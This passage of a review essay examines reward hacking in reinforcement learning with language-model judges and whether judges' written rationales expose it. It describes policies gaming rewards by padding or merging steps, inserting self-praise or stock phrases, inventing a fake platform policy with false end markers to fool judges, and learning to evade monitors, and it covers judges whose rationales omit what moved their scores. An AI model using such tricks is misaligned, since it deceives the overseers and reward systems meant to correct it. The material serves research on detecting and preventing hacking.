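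The training reward and the average number of steps per solution rose together. Rahman and colleagues show two solutions to the same problem about number bases, a 19-step solution from training step 80 and a 39-step solution from training step 270. Both reach the correct answer, 70. The longer one mistakenly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16, then discards it two steps later. If the reward model detects the mistake, the reward falls by about 0.010, compared with 0.021 for the same mistake in a 19-step solution.

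In this case, every rationale could be both sound and faithful. The reward model might correctly explain that each tiny step is valid, and a developer who read all 39 rationales would find nothing to object to, because the fault is in the formula that turns the marks into a reward. The fault is easier to see in a chart of the number of steps, although someone reading the rationales might notice how trivial the approved steps had become.

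The opposite happened under a formula that divides the credit for each step by the number of steps. Ten correct steps earn 0.1 each, while a single correct step earns 1, so the policy began to put its whole solution into one step. The reward model still tried to divide the text into several steps, but it usually marked the first part as correct, so the policy got its credit.

With a third method, the reward model itself made errors. The method keeps a positive advantage only for steps marked correct and a negative advantage only for steps marked incorrect. Solutions again kept getting longer, and the reward model, which did poorly on long solutions, marked few of their steps as wrong. A step marked correct in a failed solution is not penalized, so each missed error reduces the total penalty for that solution. A developer could find these missed errors by checking the rationales against the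 mathematics, but that check wouldn't reveal the flaw in the first formula.

Rahman and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the lack of a penalty on the number of steps, but they don't explain how to calculate one.

### Watching length during a run

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes monitoring of this kind in a large commercial project. The company used a generative reward model for tasks that fixed rules couldn't score. For questions with known answers, the model used a five-level scale to grade how well a response agreed with the reference answer. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, it compared the response with a reference answer and returned −1, 0 or 1.

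MiniMax's reward model preferred longer responses even when a shorter one reasoned better. MiniMax first tried to remove this bias before training the policy. It varied the length and quality of the reward model's training examples, added adversarial ones, and changed the model's architecture. These measures often looked adequate in offline tests but did not stop the bias from affecting the policy during reinforcement learning.

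MiniMax therefore watched for the bias throughout the run, using metrics meant to detect when the policy was writing longer responses to gain reward without getting better at the tasks or reasoning more deeply. When the metrics detected this, the team immediately recalibrated the reward model. MiniMax also clipped and normalized rewards to limit the effect of extreme values.

This is the only one of these accounts in which a team planned to correct its reward model while the policy was still learning. *MiniMax-M1* leaves out the details another team would need to judge or copy the method. It gives no thresholds, doesn't say how often the alarm went off or how quickly the policy recovered, and doesn't explain how the team measured success at open-ended tasks, where the biased reward model was the main source of scores. Its description of the monitoring also doesn't mention reading the reward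 model's judgments.

A length metric has an advantage over those judgments because a word count doesn't depend on the judge's account of itself. But length alone can't identify the cause of a problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compares three reward configurations for a model that reasons about audio. With rubric-based rewards and no length penalty, response length exploded without a matching gain in correctness. With ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the outcome, responses shrank to almost nothing. Length stayed stable when the reward combined the rubrics with a length penalty.

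The first failure made responses longer, and the second, which occurred without the rubrics, made them shorter. An alarm that responds only to growth in length would miss the second, as it would have missed the one-word answers that fooled Qwen2.5-72B. A developer who sees length change in either direction still has to read some responses, and perhaps the judge's comments on them, to learn whether the judge, the formula or the task is responsible.

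### What goes unreported

These cases show that a team can trace a rising reward to a specific fault in a generative reward model and repair it, but not how often this succeeds. A team that misses an exploit has no diagnosis to publish, even if it read a thousand rationales and found them all reasonable. The number of exploited runs that went undiagnosed is therefore unknown.

The published exploits are also unusually easy to recognize. A placeholder, a lone "Solution" or a stray matrix problem looks wrong to anyone who opens the record. The misread criterion in the fever example is much harder to spot because the answers still look like ordinary medical advice. Most developers may face something closer to Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, in which policies met more of the safety criteria but judges did not rate them as safer. With faults of that kind, a rationale could add much more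 to what a reader learns from the response, but it could also mislead the reader more easily.

Neither Salimi and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues report when in training someone first became suspicious, so it's also unclear how early reading the rationales could have helped. To measure the value of the rationales, a team would need to record when suspicion began, have one person diagnose the fault from the responses and scores alone, and give another person the rationales as well. The team would also need to know the right diagnosis, which is why some researchers plant a bias in the judge before training starts.

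## Training experiments with an independent measure of quality

A judge's average score usually rises during training, whether the policy is getting better or exploiting the judge. Rahman and colleagues could tell the difference because mathematics problems have known answers. Medical advice and creative writing have no answer key, so researchers need a second measure of quality, separate from the reward, to tell when hacking began.

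Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Hacking increases the bias, but a training log contains only the sum of bias and true quality, so a rise of 0.1 could come from either.

### A bias planted in the judge

Their solution is to add a bias of known size. In their test environment, CHERRL, the policy's reward is

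reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The clean score, between 0 and 1, comes from an ordinary judge that applies the rubric. A second judge gives a bonus of 1 if it finds a particular feature and 0 if it doesn't. A mediocre response with the feature can therefore earn as much as a perfect one without it. The policy trains only on the total, but Wang and colleagues record both parts.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with GRPO and used the larger Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. The prompts came from VerInstruct, which contains instruction-following tasks, or HealthBench, which contains health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On each dataset, they tested four biases in separate runs: a preference for certain words (lexical), blessing phrases (tone), self-praise, and a fixed layout (format). Six of the eight runs ended in hacking. In the other two, which tested the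 tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench, the policy never exploited the bias, possibly because it rarely wrote such responses to those prompts and so rarely received the bonus.

Wang and colleagues date the onset using two signals. The first is the average gap between the reward and the clean score, which equals half the share of responses that earn the bonus. The second is the share of top-scoring responses in which a fixed text search finds the shortcut. The onset is the first training step at which both signals, averaged over five steps, reach their thresholds. No single pair of thresholds is obviously right, so they tried 12 pairs, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and from 15% to 30% for the share. They took the most frequent result as the reference onset and used the earliest and latest results as the ends of an interval around it.

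This onset marks when the shortcut spreads. Neither signal requires true quality to stall or fall, so the policy may still be improving in other ways at that point. The policies trained on HealthBench with the lexical and tone biases scored 44.4 and 43.2 on that benchmark, slightly above the original model's 42.8 but below the 47.4 of a policy trained without a planted bias. The policy trained with the self-praise bias fell to 36.1. On VerInstruct, all three policies that hacked ended up worse at following instructions than the original model.

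The clean score also comes from a model and can be wrong. Two of the researchers graded responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. An error of that size could make it unclear whether quality fell, and it could shift the onset somewhat. The clean score cancels out of the gap, but it still helps determine which responses count as top-scoring for the second signal.

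### How soon a policy finds a bias

| Run | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Reference onset (interval) | Detection agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 | No alarm |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 | No alarm |
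| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 | No alarm |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |

The onsets range from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues explain the differences by how often the rewarded feature appears in good responses before any hacking begins:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in responses with a clean score above 0.5 / odds of the feature in the others

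If 10% of the good responses and 18% of the others praise themselves, the odds of self-praise are 0.11 and 0.22, a ratio of about 0.5. Training on the task itself then tends to make self-praise less common, so the policy takes a long time to find the bonus. Training doesn't have this effect on a friendly closing phrase that is just as common in good health answers as in bad ones.

The table fits this explanation fairly well, but it contains only six runs. Wang and colleagues also repeated two of them, HealthBench lexical and VerInstruct format, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and report that the relation still held. Their figures don't support this when the two runs are compared with each other, because at both bonus sizes the format bias had the higher odds ratio but its onset came more than 180 steps later.

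If the relation is real, people who read rationales would have trouble noticing the biases that a policy finds first. Those biases would reward the features that look most natural in a good answer, so a judge's remark in favor of such a feature would also look reasonable.

Once the policy has found a bias, developers may have little time to react. In the HealthBench lexical run, the share of top-scoring responses with the shortcut rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. A developer who read a sample every 50 steps could miss the whole rise. Doubling the bonus to 1.0 moved the onset from step 91 to step 70, but the rise from 20% to 60% still took 20 steps. GRPO may be part of the reason, since it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the bonus accounts for most of the differences within a group, increasing it hardly changes the advantages.

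The format bias spread much more slowly, taking 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Qwen3-4B seems to have trouble producing the required layout. When the researchers explicitly asked for that layout, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features.

### Finding the onset without the judge's explanations

Wang and colleagues also built a language model agent that searches a training log for the onset. It can read records, count phrases and run its own Python code. The records it receives include the step, prompt, response, total reward and rubric, but not the clean score, the bonus or any explanation from a judge. Its log is therefore about as informative as one from a scalar reward model with the rubrics attached.

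In successful searches, the agent compares early responses with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, and counts how often it appears at various training steps. It then looks more closely at the steps where the count begins to rise. This is much like searching a log of rationales for a suspicious reason, except that the agent searches the responses.

The best version of the agent placed the onset inside the reference interval in four of the six runs and missed it by five and six steps in the other two, for a total error of 11 steps. This total makes the agent look slightly more accurate than it was, because the interval for the format bias is 142 steps wide. Measured against the single reference steps, its errors add up to 120 steps, 82 of them from the format-bias run. The agent cost about five cents per run.

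The researchers compared it with a fixed monitor, a language model that reads three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. This monitor sees the policy's reasoning as well as its answers, but it can't go back to compare steps. It flagged none of the three HealthBench runs, even when it was shown the scores. A warm closing line looks normal in a single health answer and only becomes suspicious when almost every answer has one. The same is probably true of a judge's remarks about such lines, which is a reason to count those remarks over the run as well as read them individually.

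The search method matters as well as the model. A general-purpose coding agent running the same model as the best detection agent also detected hacking in all six runs, but its estimates fell outside the intervals by a total of 80 steps.

These results don't show that the agent could have stopped a run in time. The agent worked after training had finished and had late responses to compare, which wouldn't have existed yet at step 86 of a live run. The test also excluded the two runs without hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

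The agent is less reliable at identifying what the shortcut is than when it began. In the VerInstruct lexical run, it correctly noticed that the policy was repeating the word "empower". In the HealthBench lexical run, it cited the phrase "feel free" as evidence but called the problem length inflation. It described the tone bias as padding with meta-commentary. A developer who relied on the label "length inflation" might add a length penalty and leave the reward for the phrase in place.

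A judge's rationales might be most useful here. If the judge approved of an invitation to ask further questions in many of them, the developer would have a reason to test that phrase separately from length. Wang and colleagues gave their agent no rationales, so their experiment shows only what can be done without them.

The next step is to run the same agent on the same logs with and without a column of rationales. CHERRL's current design would make the bias too easy to find with rationales, since a separate judge that only looks for a phrase would presumably mention it. A fairer test would use a single judge that applies both the rubric and the planted bias.

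### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the independent measure is a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers call the gold-standard judge. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores. Some of these small judges write only the score, while others first write out their reasoning, which they learned to do by imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning. The researchers then used the small judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold-standard judge grade the policies on 1,000 other prompts.

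Before policy training, judges with and without reasoning seemed about equally good. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the largest judge without reasoning (14 billion parameters) scored 87.8, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored 85.9.

The judges behaved differently when used as rewards. Policies trained with judges that write only a score eventually earned almost the maximum from the training judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed this decline but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. Rubrics written by the gold judge improved the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement to 89.7, but the policies still hacked it. With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores rose, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

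The runs with these reasoning judges produced reward hacking that the gap between the two scores did not reveal. When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits worth changing, one trained model refused and cited a platform policy. It then wrote a false marker for the end of its response, praised its own refusal, and invented a policy that forbids essays about habits. Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 of its responses by hand and found that it used this strategy consistently.

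The second measure failed because it wasn't independent enough. The reasoning judges had learned to reason like the gold judge, so the gold judge was likely to overrate the same responses they did. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the gold judge's scores but not its reasoning, the policies again earned high scores from the training judge but not from the gold judge, which supports this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the reasoning judges as having moved the hacking to the gold judge.

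The deception also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a fixed opponent. On its creative-writing prompts, the policy that refused to write the essay scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5, even though it was trained from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Policies trained from two Qwen models scored lower.

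The gold judge's score is also hard to interpret in the comparison of short and long reasoning. Training with judges that reasoned for an average of 982 tokens led to higher gold scores than training with judges that used 43. The increase may reflect both better writing and better deception, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

Reasoning judges therefore have both a benefit and a drawback for developers. They write explanations that developers can read, but in these experiments a comparison with a stronger judge showed nothing wrong when the training judge reasoned. The same comparison exposed the hacking when the training judge wrote only a score.

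### What a deceived judge's rationale is worth

Liu and colleagues print the gold judge's reasoning about the refused essay. The judge treats the invented policy as real, concludes that it must not allow a 350-word essay, and calls the refusal correct. It also writes that the response contains no adversarial content, which its instructions told it to check for. It gives the response a score of 9.

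Someone who read only this rationale might accept it, because refusing a forbidden request is right. The rationale is unsound because no such policy exists, but it may well be faithful, since the invented policy probably influenced the verdict. Only an edit-and-rescore test could confirm that influence.

The explanation is useful to a developer because it relies on a policy against essays. Neither the user's request nor the judge's instructions contain such a policy, so the judge must have taken it from the response. A developer who checks this learns that the score is wrong and how the model being trained obtained it. The judge's assurance that the response isn't adversarial is not evidence, because a judge that had been tricked would also give it.

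GPT-4.1 made a similar mistake about a policy trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses. A user asked for a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy's response contained a script, then a longer version of the user's request with added demands, such as two exact headings and the word "done" at the end. GPT-4.1 listed these demands as the user's requirements and marked down the opponent's response for ignoring them. It also wrote that the policy's response included no extra information, although the response repeated the script several times and contained dozens of false endings.

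The benchmark's instructions require GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before judging the others. This ought to give it an independent standard, but GPT-4.1 wrote its answer in the format that the policy had invented.

Anyone with the original prompt can refute both rationales in seconds. A program could do much of this by listing the rules and requirements each rationale mentions and flagging any that appear in neither the prompt nor the rubric. If a language model makes the comparison, it would be sensible not to show it the response, which contains the deceptive text, though the rationale may repeat enough of that text to mislead the model anyway. Liu and colleagues didn't try this, but they rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, and it still failed to detect it.

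These examples are limited evidence. The printed rationales come from the gold judge and GPT-4.1, whereas a developer's log would contain the reasoning of the small judge used in training. A reader would also spot the trick even sooner from the responses than from the rationales, because a refusal to write a harmless essay looks wrong at first glance. As with Salimi and colleagues' placeholders, the rationale mainly helps explain the high score.

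### Wrong credits and missing criteria

A panel of judges from different companies should be harder to fool than a single model. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as their three reference judges, which let them separate two sources of hacking. One is verifier failure, where the training judge credits criteria that the response doesn't meet. The other is a rubric that leaves out something that matters, which can be a problem even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

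Even this panel gives only an opinion, though a stronger one. Its members agree with human graders about as much as human graders agree with each other. *Checking the Checkers* tested 18 judges on the harder half of disputed rubric items and reports balanced accuracies from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%.

To follow verifier failure through a run, Mahmoud and colleagues look at the new credits that the training judge gives at each 25-step checkpoint. They define

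exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, much of what the policy appeared to learn was wrong from the first checkpoint, and the wrong share grew. Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in these runs, followed a similar pattern. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. GPT-4o-mini's own reward did not show this decline, since it was highest at or near the final checkpoint.

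Reading new credits is also an efficient way to find rationales that expose a judge's mistake. Suppose that one in five wrong credits comes with such a rationale. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria before training, so a developer would have to read 144 random verdicts for a 95% chance of seeing one. Late in the medical run, reading 22 new credits would be enough. Identifying new credits requires only the training judge's verdicts on a fixed set of prompts, not a panel.

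The judges in these runs had to write an explanation before each verdict, and these explanations can reveal verifier failure. If a criterion requires both the dose of a drug and the length of treatment, and a judge gives credit after an explanation that mentions only the dose, a reader can see that the credit is wrong. An explanation could still falsely state that both are present.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a sign of trouble that requires no judge at all. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, had the policy write ten responses to each of 300 questions, and measured how probable it found those responses with and without the rubric:

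gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write when shown it. In each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training and start reading the logged explanations, but it doesn't identify which criterion is faulty.

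A better judge doesn't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, a panel of three models preferred the trained policy's responses to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07, but conciseness had fallen by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. Language-model judges often favor longer responses, but without the rubric these judges preferred the shorter ones.

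The probable reason, though the evidence is only correlational, is that most of the criteria reward a response for containing something. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of the first group to meeting 42.5%, but met slightly fewer of the second. They also became much longer and made more incorrect claims.

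A stronger judge still reduces the decline in quality. In the medical runs, overall quality without the rubric fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

Reading the judge's rationales would do little to reveal a missing criterion. Each rationale may correctly explain that the response includes a required fact, but no criterion covers whether the rest of the response is bloated or false. Every rationale can be sound and faithful while the reward is faulty, as with the formula that rewarded Rahman and colleagues' policy for splitting its steps.

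The rubric is a better place to look, and a developer can count its criteria of each kind before training starts. During the run, the developer could also have a judge compare early and late responses without the rubric and explain its preference. Those explanations could mention padding or false claims, which rationales for individual criteria need not mention.

After finding a fault, a developer can run a monitor on every response and subtract reward whenever it detects the fault. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that simple penalties like this often fail because the policy can learn to evade the monitor. More careful designs worked considerably better, but none removed the hacking completely without some loss of performance.

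## Experiments on whether a rationale names what moved the score

A judge's naming rate is the share of affected verdicts whose rationale mentions the cause. To measure it, researchers need verdicts whose cause they already know. They can create these by attaching an irrelevant label to each of two responses and then swapping the labels. If the judge changes its choice while the responses stay the same, the labels must have changed the verdict, and researchers can check whether the rationale mentions them.

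### Swapping a label

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad and colleagues gave six language-model judges pairs of responses from ELI5, which contains Reddit questions with long explanatory answers, and LitBench, which contains creative writing. Below each pair, the prompt gave an invented fact about each response, for example that the first dated from 2025 and the second from 1950. Other labels gave the response's source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown) or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. Each judge saw every pair twice, with these labels swapped the second time. Each condition had 100 pairs, and the judges ran at temperature 0 to keep random sampling from changing their verdicts.

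Two measures summarize the results:

verdict shift rate = share of pairs in which the judge picks the first response − the same share with the labels swapped

cue acknowledgment rate = share of rationales that refer to the label

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), a smaller forerunner, gives the figures behind one of these shifts. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72 of 100 pairs when it was labeled as newer and in 42 when it was labeled as older, a shift of 30 percentage points.

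The later paper's text defines the shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that change, but its tables report the net difference. If 40 verdicts moved toward the newer response and 10 toward the older one, the table would show 30, although 50 verdicts had changed. The published shifts are therefore lower bounds on the proportion of verdicts that changed.

The acknowledgment rate isn't the naming rate either, because it counts all rationales, including those for verdicts the label didn't affect. On factual questions with date labels, Qwen3-235B shifted by 32 points and mentioned the dates in 114 of its 200 rationales (57%). The affected verdicts could all be among those 114 or all among the other 86, so the naming rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the acknowledgment rate is zero, however, the naming rate must also be zero.

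### Large shifts and silent rationales

The acknowledgment rate was often zero. With date labels on creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points toward the supposedly newer story, and its rationales never mentioned a date. Across the tables for all six kinds of label, 36 combinations of label, dataset and judge had a shift of at least 10 points. In 19 of these, no rationale mentioned the label. Only five had an acknowledgment rate above 10%, and all five involved Qwen3-235B or Gemma-3-27B.

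Even these two judges were inconsistent across tasks. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its rationales on factual questions but in only 5% on creative writing, although the dates shifted its verdicts by similar amounts, 32 and 29 points. For Gemma-3-27B, the rates were 46% and zero, with shifts of 37 and 31 points. A developer who tests a judge on one kind of task can't assume that its rationales will name what moved its verdicts as often on another.

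Judges may be more likely to mention a label that could pass as a legitimate reason. An answer's date and its author's education can matter when the question is about science, but have little to do with whether a story is good. The results for ethnicity don't fit this explanation. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its rationales and Gemma-3-27B in 25%, although ethnicity is no reason to prefer one factual answer over another.

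The rationales' mentions of ethnicity also didn't correspond to a consistent effect on the verdicts. Swapping the ethnicity labels shifted Qwen3-235B's verdicts by 3 points and didn't shift Gemma-3-27B's, which shows no clear preference for either label. A developer who found ethnicity in almost half of a judge's rationales would still have good reason to suspect racial bias, so reading rationales can raise false alarms as well as miss real errors.

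The method used to count mentions also makes some difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared two methods with human labels on 50 reasoning traces from chat models solving mathematics problems. A language model matched the human labels on 49 traces and a keyword search matched them on 45. All five keyword errors were false positives. *Beyond Accuracy* also notes that even a correctly identified mention doesn't prove that the bias caused the answer. Marioriyad and colleagues don't explain how they counted mentions.

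In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash never acknowledged a label, even when an "expert" label shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18 points. Both label studies report the same shifts for GPT-4o with date labels, 30 and 16 points, so the later paper probably reuses the earlier runs. The evidence that GPT-4o's verdicts follow dates may therefore come from only one set of judgments.

### What a reader would have found

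The table below applies the detection formula from the fever example, 1 − (1 − pa)^n, to the measured rates, with the same assumption as before that an error affects 5% of the records. It uses the acknowledgment rate as the naming rate, which may be too high or too low.

| Judge, label and task | Verdict shift | Acknowledgment rate | Records for a 95% chance | Chance with 300 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
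| Qwen3-235B, education, factual | 51 points | 76% | 78 | Over 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, date, factual | 32 points | 57% | 104 | Over 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, education, creative | 74 points | 13% | 460 | 86% |
| Qwen3-235B, date, creative | 29 points | 5% | 1,197 | 53% |
| GPT-4o, education, factual | 14 points | 2.5% | 2,396 | 31% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, education, creative | 65 points | 1.5% | 3,993 | 20% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, date, creative | 71 points | 0% | No number is enough | 0% |

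A developer who reads 300 rationales would almost certainly find the error in the first two cases and probably miss it in the last three. The size of the shift poorly predicts which errors the developer would find. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's preference for newer stories was among the strongest biases in the study, but its rationales showed no sign of it.

The true naming rate could be above zero even if a sample contains no mentions. At least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts were affected, one in each pair that changed, and zero mentions among 71 verdicts is compatible with a naming rate of up to 4% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a reader would need about 1,450 records.

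### Five conditions for nearly equal summaries

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) put labels on pairs of summaries that gave the judge almost no other basis for choosing between them. In most of their tests, both summaries of a document were paraphrases by the same language model. When two people compared a sample of 100 pairs, one rated 94 of them as ties and the other rated 92 as ties.

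The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the Blind condition, the summaries had no labels. In Truth, the first summary was labeled as the work of a language model and the second as the work of a traditional program that extracts sentences. Flip swapped these labels. In most pairs, a language model had written both summaries, so even the Truth labels were partly false. Placebo added a credible but uninformative badge. In Reveal-After, the judge gave a verdict under the Flip labels, then saw the Truth labels and judged again.

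The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred the first summary when it gave a verdict followed by a brief explanation. The last column shows how often each judge changed its verdict in Reveal-After.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo | Changed after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 | 78% |
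| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 | 83% |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 | 82% |

Without labels, the judges split their choices almost evenly. Adding labels changed hundreds of verdicts, but the presence of the labels, or the way the prompt displayed them, may have had more effect than their content. All five judges still favored the first summary under the Flip labels, whereas a simple preference for summaries by language models should have moved them toward the second. If so, a rationale that credited the language model's better writing would look like an honest admission but give the wrong cause.

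The Reveal-After figures are just as hard to interpret. Mistral-7B always chose the first summary under both Flip and Truth, so changing the labels shouldn't by itself have altered its verdicts, but the model changed 76% of them. It may have done so just because it was asked a second time. A control in which the judge reconsiders with the same labels would show how much of the effect this explains, but Tapwal and colleagues don't report one. They also give no confidence intervals.

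Software compared each explanation with descriptions of the two labels and recorded which it resembled more, a looser measure than checking for explicit mention of the label. Under misleading labels, and counting only the verdicts that matched the Blind ones, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations were closer to the description of the misleading label. Llama-3.1-8B's figure was between 25% and 35%, and the other three judges stayed at or below 10%. This method can detect an explanation that praises a summary's fluency because of a language-model label without mentioning the label, but it can't distinguish such praise from an accurate remark about the text.

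### Padding that becomes "detail"

Tapwal and colleagues also changed the summaries themselves, which is closer to what happens in a training log. In one test they padded a summary with repetition, and in another they made its tone more confident without changing the facts. With the ordinary prompt, each change moved 4% to 11% of the verdicts toward the altered summary. The explanations echoed the padding in 30% to 55% of cases and the confident tone in 48% to 67%.

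These rates are much higher than most of the acknowledgment rates for labels, but they measure something different. Tapwal and colleagues tested whether a judge would reward length and call it detail, or reward an assertive tone and call it precision. Such a rationale hints at what raised the score but describes it as a strength of the response. A developer who reads "more detailed" still has to check whether the extra text adds any facts. Judges often praise detail anyway, so the rate would be more informative if the study had also included the rate for unpadded pairs.

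*Judging the Judges* (2026) illustrates why a rationale's wording alone isn't enough to identify what moved the score. The study used 50 pairs in which the longer response mostly added filler, and other pairs in which the longer response was more complete. Three judges preferred the padded responses, scoring between +0.24 and +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. The same judges picked the complete response over a truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases. They could recognize missing content but also rewarded filler, so the reason "covers the topic more fully" would be true of the complete responses but false of the padded ones.

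Some biases do appear in rationales. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reports that a judge openly favored answers with citations, even when the citations were fake. The paper classes another bias, a preference for answers described as refined, as implicit because the judge's stated reasons didn't reveal it. The fake citations resemble the misread doctor criterion. In both cases the judge treats a bad reason as a good one, so it can state it openly. A judge that rewards length has to give a different reason for its explanation to sound reasonable.

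If this pattern is general, rationales would expose misread criteria more often than they expose biases toward length or tone. The studies suggest this but don't establish it, because none compared the two kinds of error using the same judge and prompt.

### Reasons before or after the verdict

Judges had to give their choice before their reason in both papers by Marioriyad and colleagues and under Tapwal and colleagues' ordinary prompt. A reason given after the choice could still name the cause, because the judge can see the label while writing the reason. Many reward models write their reasoning first, so the results of the label studies may not apply to them.

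Tapwal and colleagues tried two alternatives. One prompt told the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, but the printed output format still put the verdict before the explanation. This prompt made the judges more sensitive to padding, which changed 9% to 14% of their verdicts.

In the other alternative, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the relevant passages, and is not allowed to give a verdict. It then scores the summaries using only these notes, which it can no longer edit. The judges rated between 82% and 94% of the pairs as ties under every kind of label, close to the two people's rates, and split the remaining choices almost evenly. Padding and a confident tone changed at most 2% of the verdicts.

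This is encouraging, but the responses in each pair were nearly equal, so the test favored any method that readily declares a tie. In GRPO, a group of tied responses provides no learning signal from the reward. The method also changes several things, including the quotations and the number of steps, so the order may not explain the whole improvement.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested how the order of critique and verdict affects reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train two small policies on medical and scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. The judge wrote its critique before each verdict, after it, or not at all. A larger model then graded the policies on four test sets, for a total of 16 comparisons.

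Putting the verdict before the critique gave the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of the comparisons. Most of the benefit came with the weaker judge. In one set of runs with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the policy's average score on a science test was 0.302 when the critique came first and 0.346 when the verdict came first. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and the same policy, both orders gave 0.334. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it to a wrong verdict.

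If so, asking a weak judge for its critique before its verdict may cause some of the errors the developer wants to find. Asking for the critique afterward does less damage, but that critique is less useful for finding errors because it can't influence the verdict. Rerunning the judge in the other order on a sample wouldn't solve the problem, because the new critique would belong to the new verdict and not to the one that trained the policy.

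The verdict-first critiques also supported their verdicts more often in seven of eight settings, according to a separate model. But a critique is more likely to fit a verdict when the judge writes it to justify that verdict, so agreement between the two is no evidence that the critique is faithful. A mismatch is still worth searching for, since it shows that at least one of the two is wrong.

Mismatches between a score and its rationale can also arise from the way software reads the verdict. Some systems take the verdict from the probabilities of the judge's first token. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that judges open with one answer and conclude with the other after reasoning in up to 5.5% of pairs. For those pairs, a training log that combined the first token with the full text would contain a reward for one response and an argument for the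 other.

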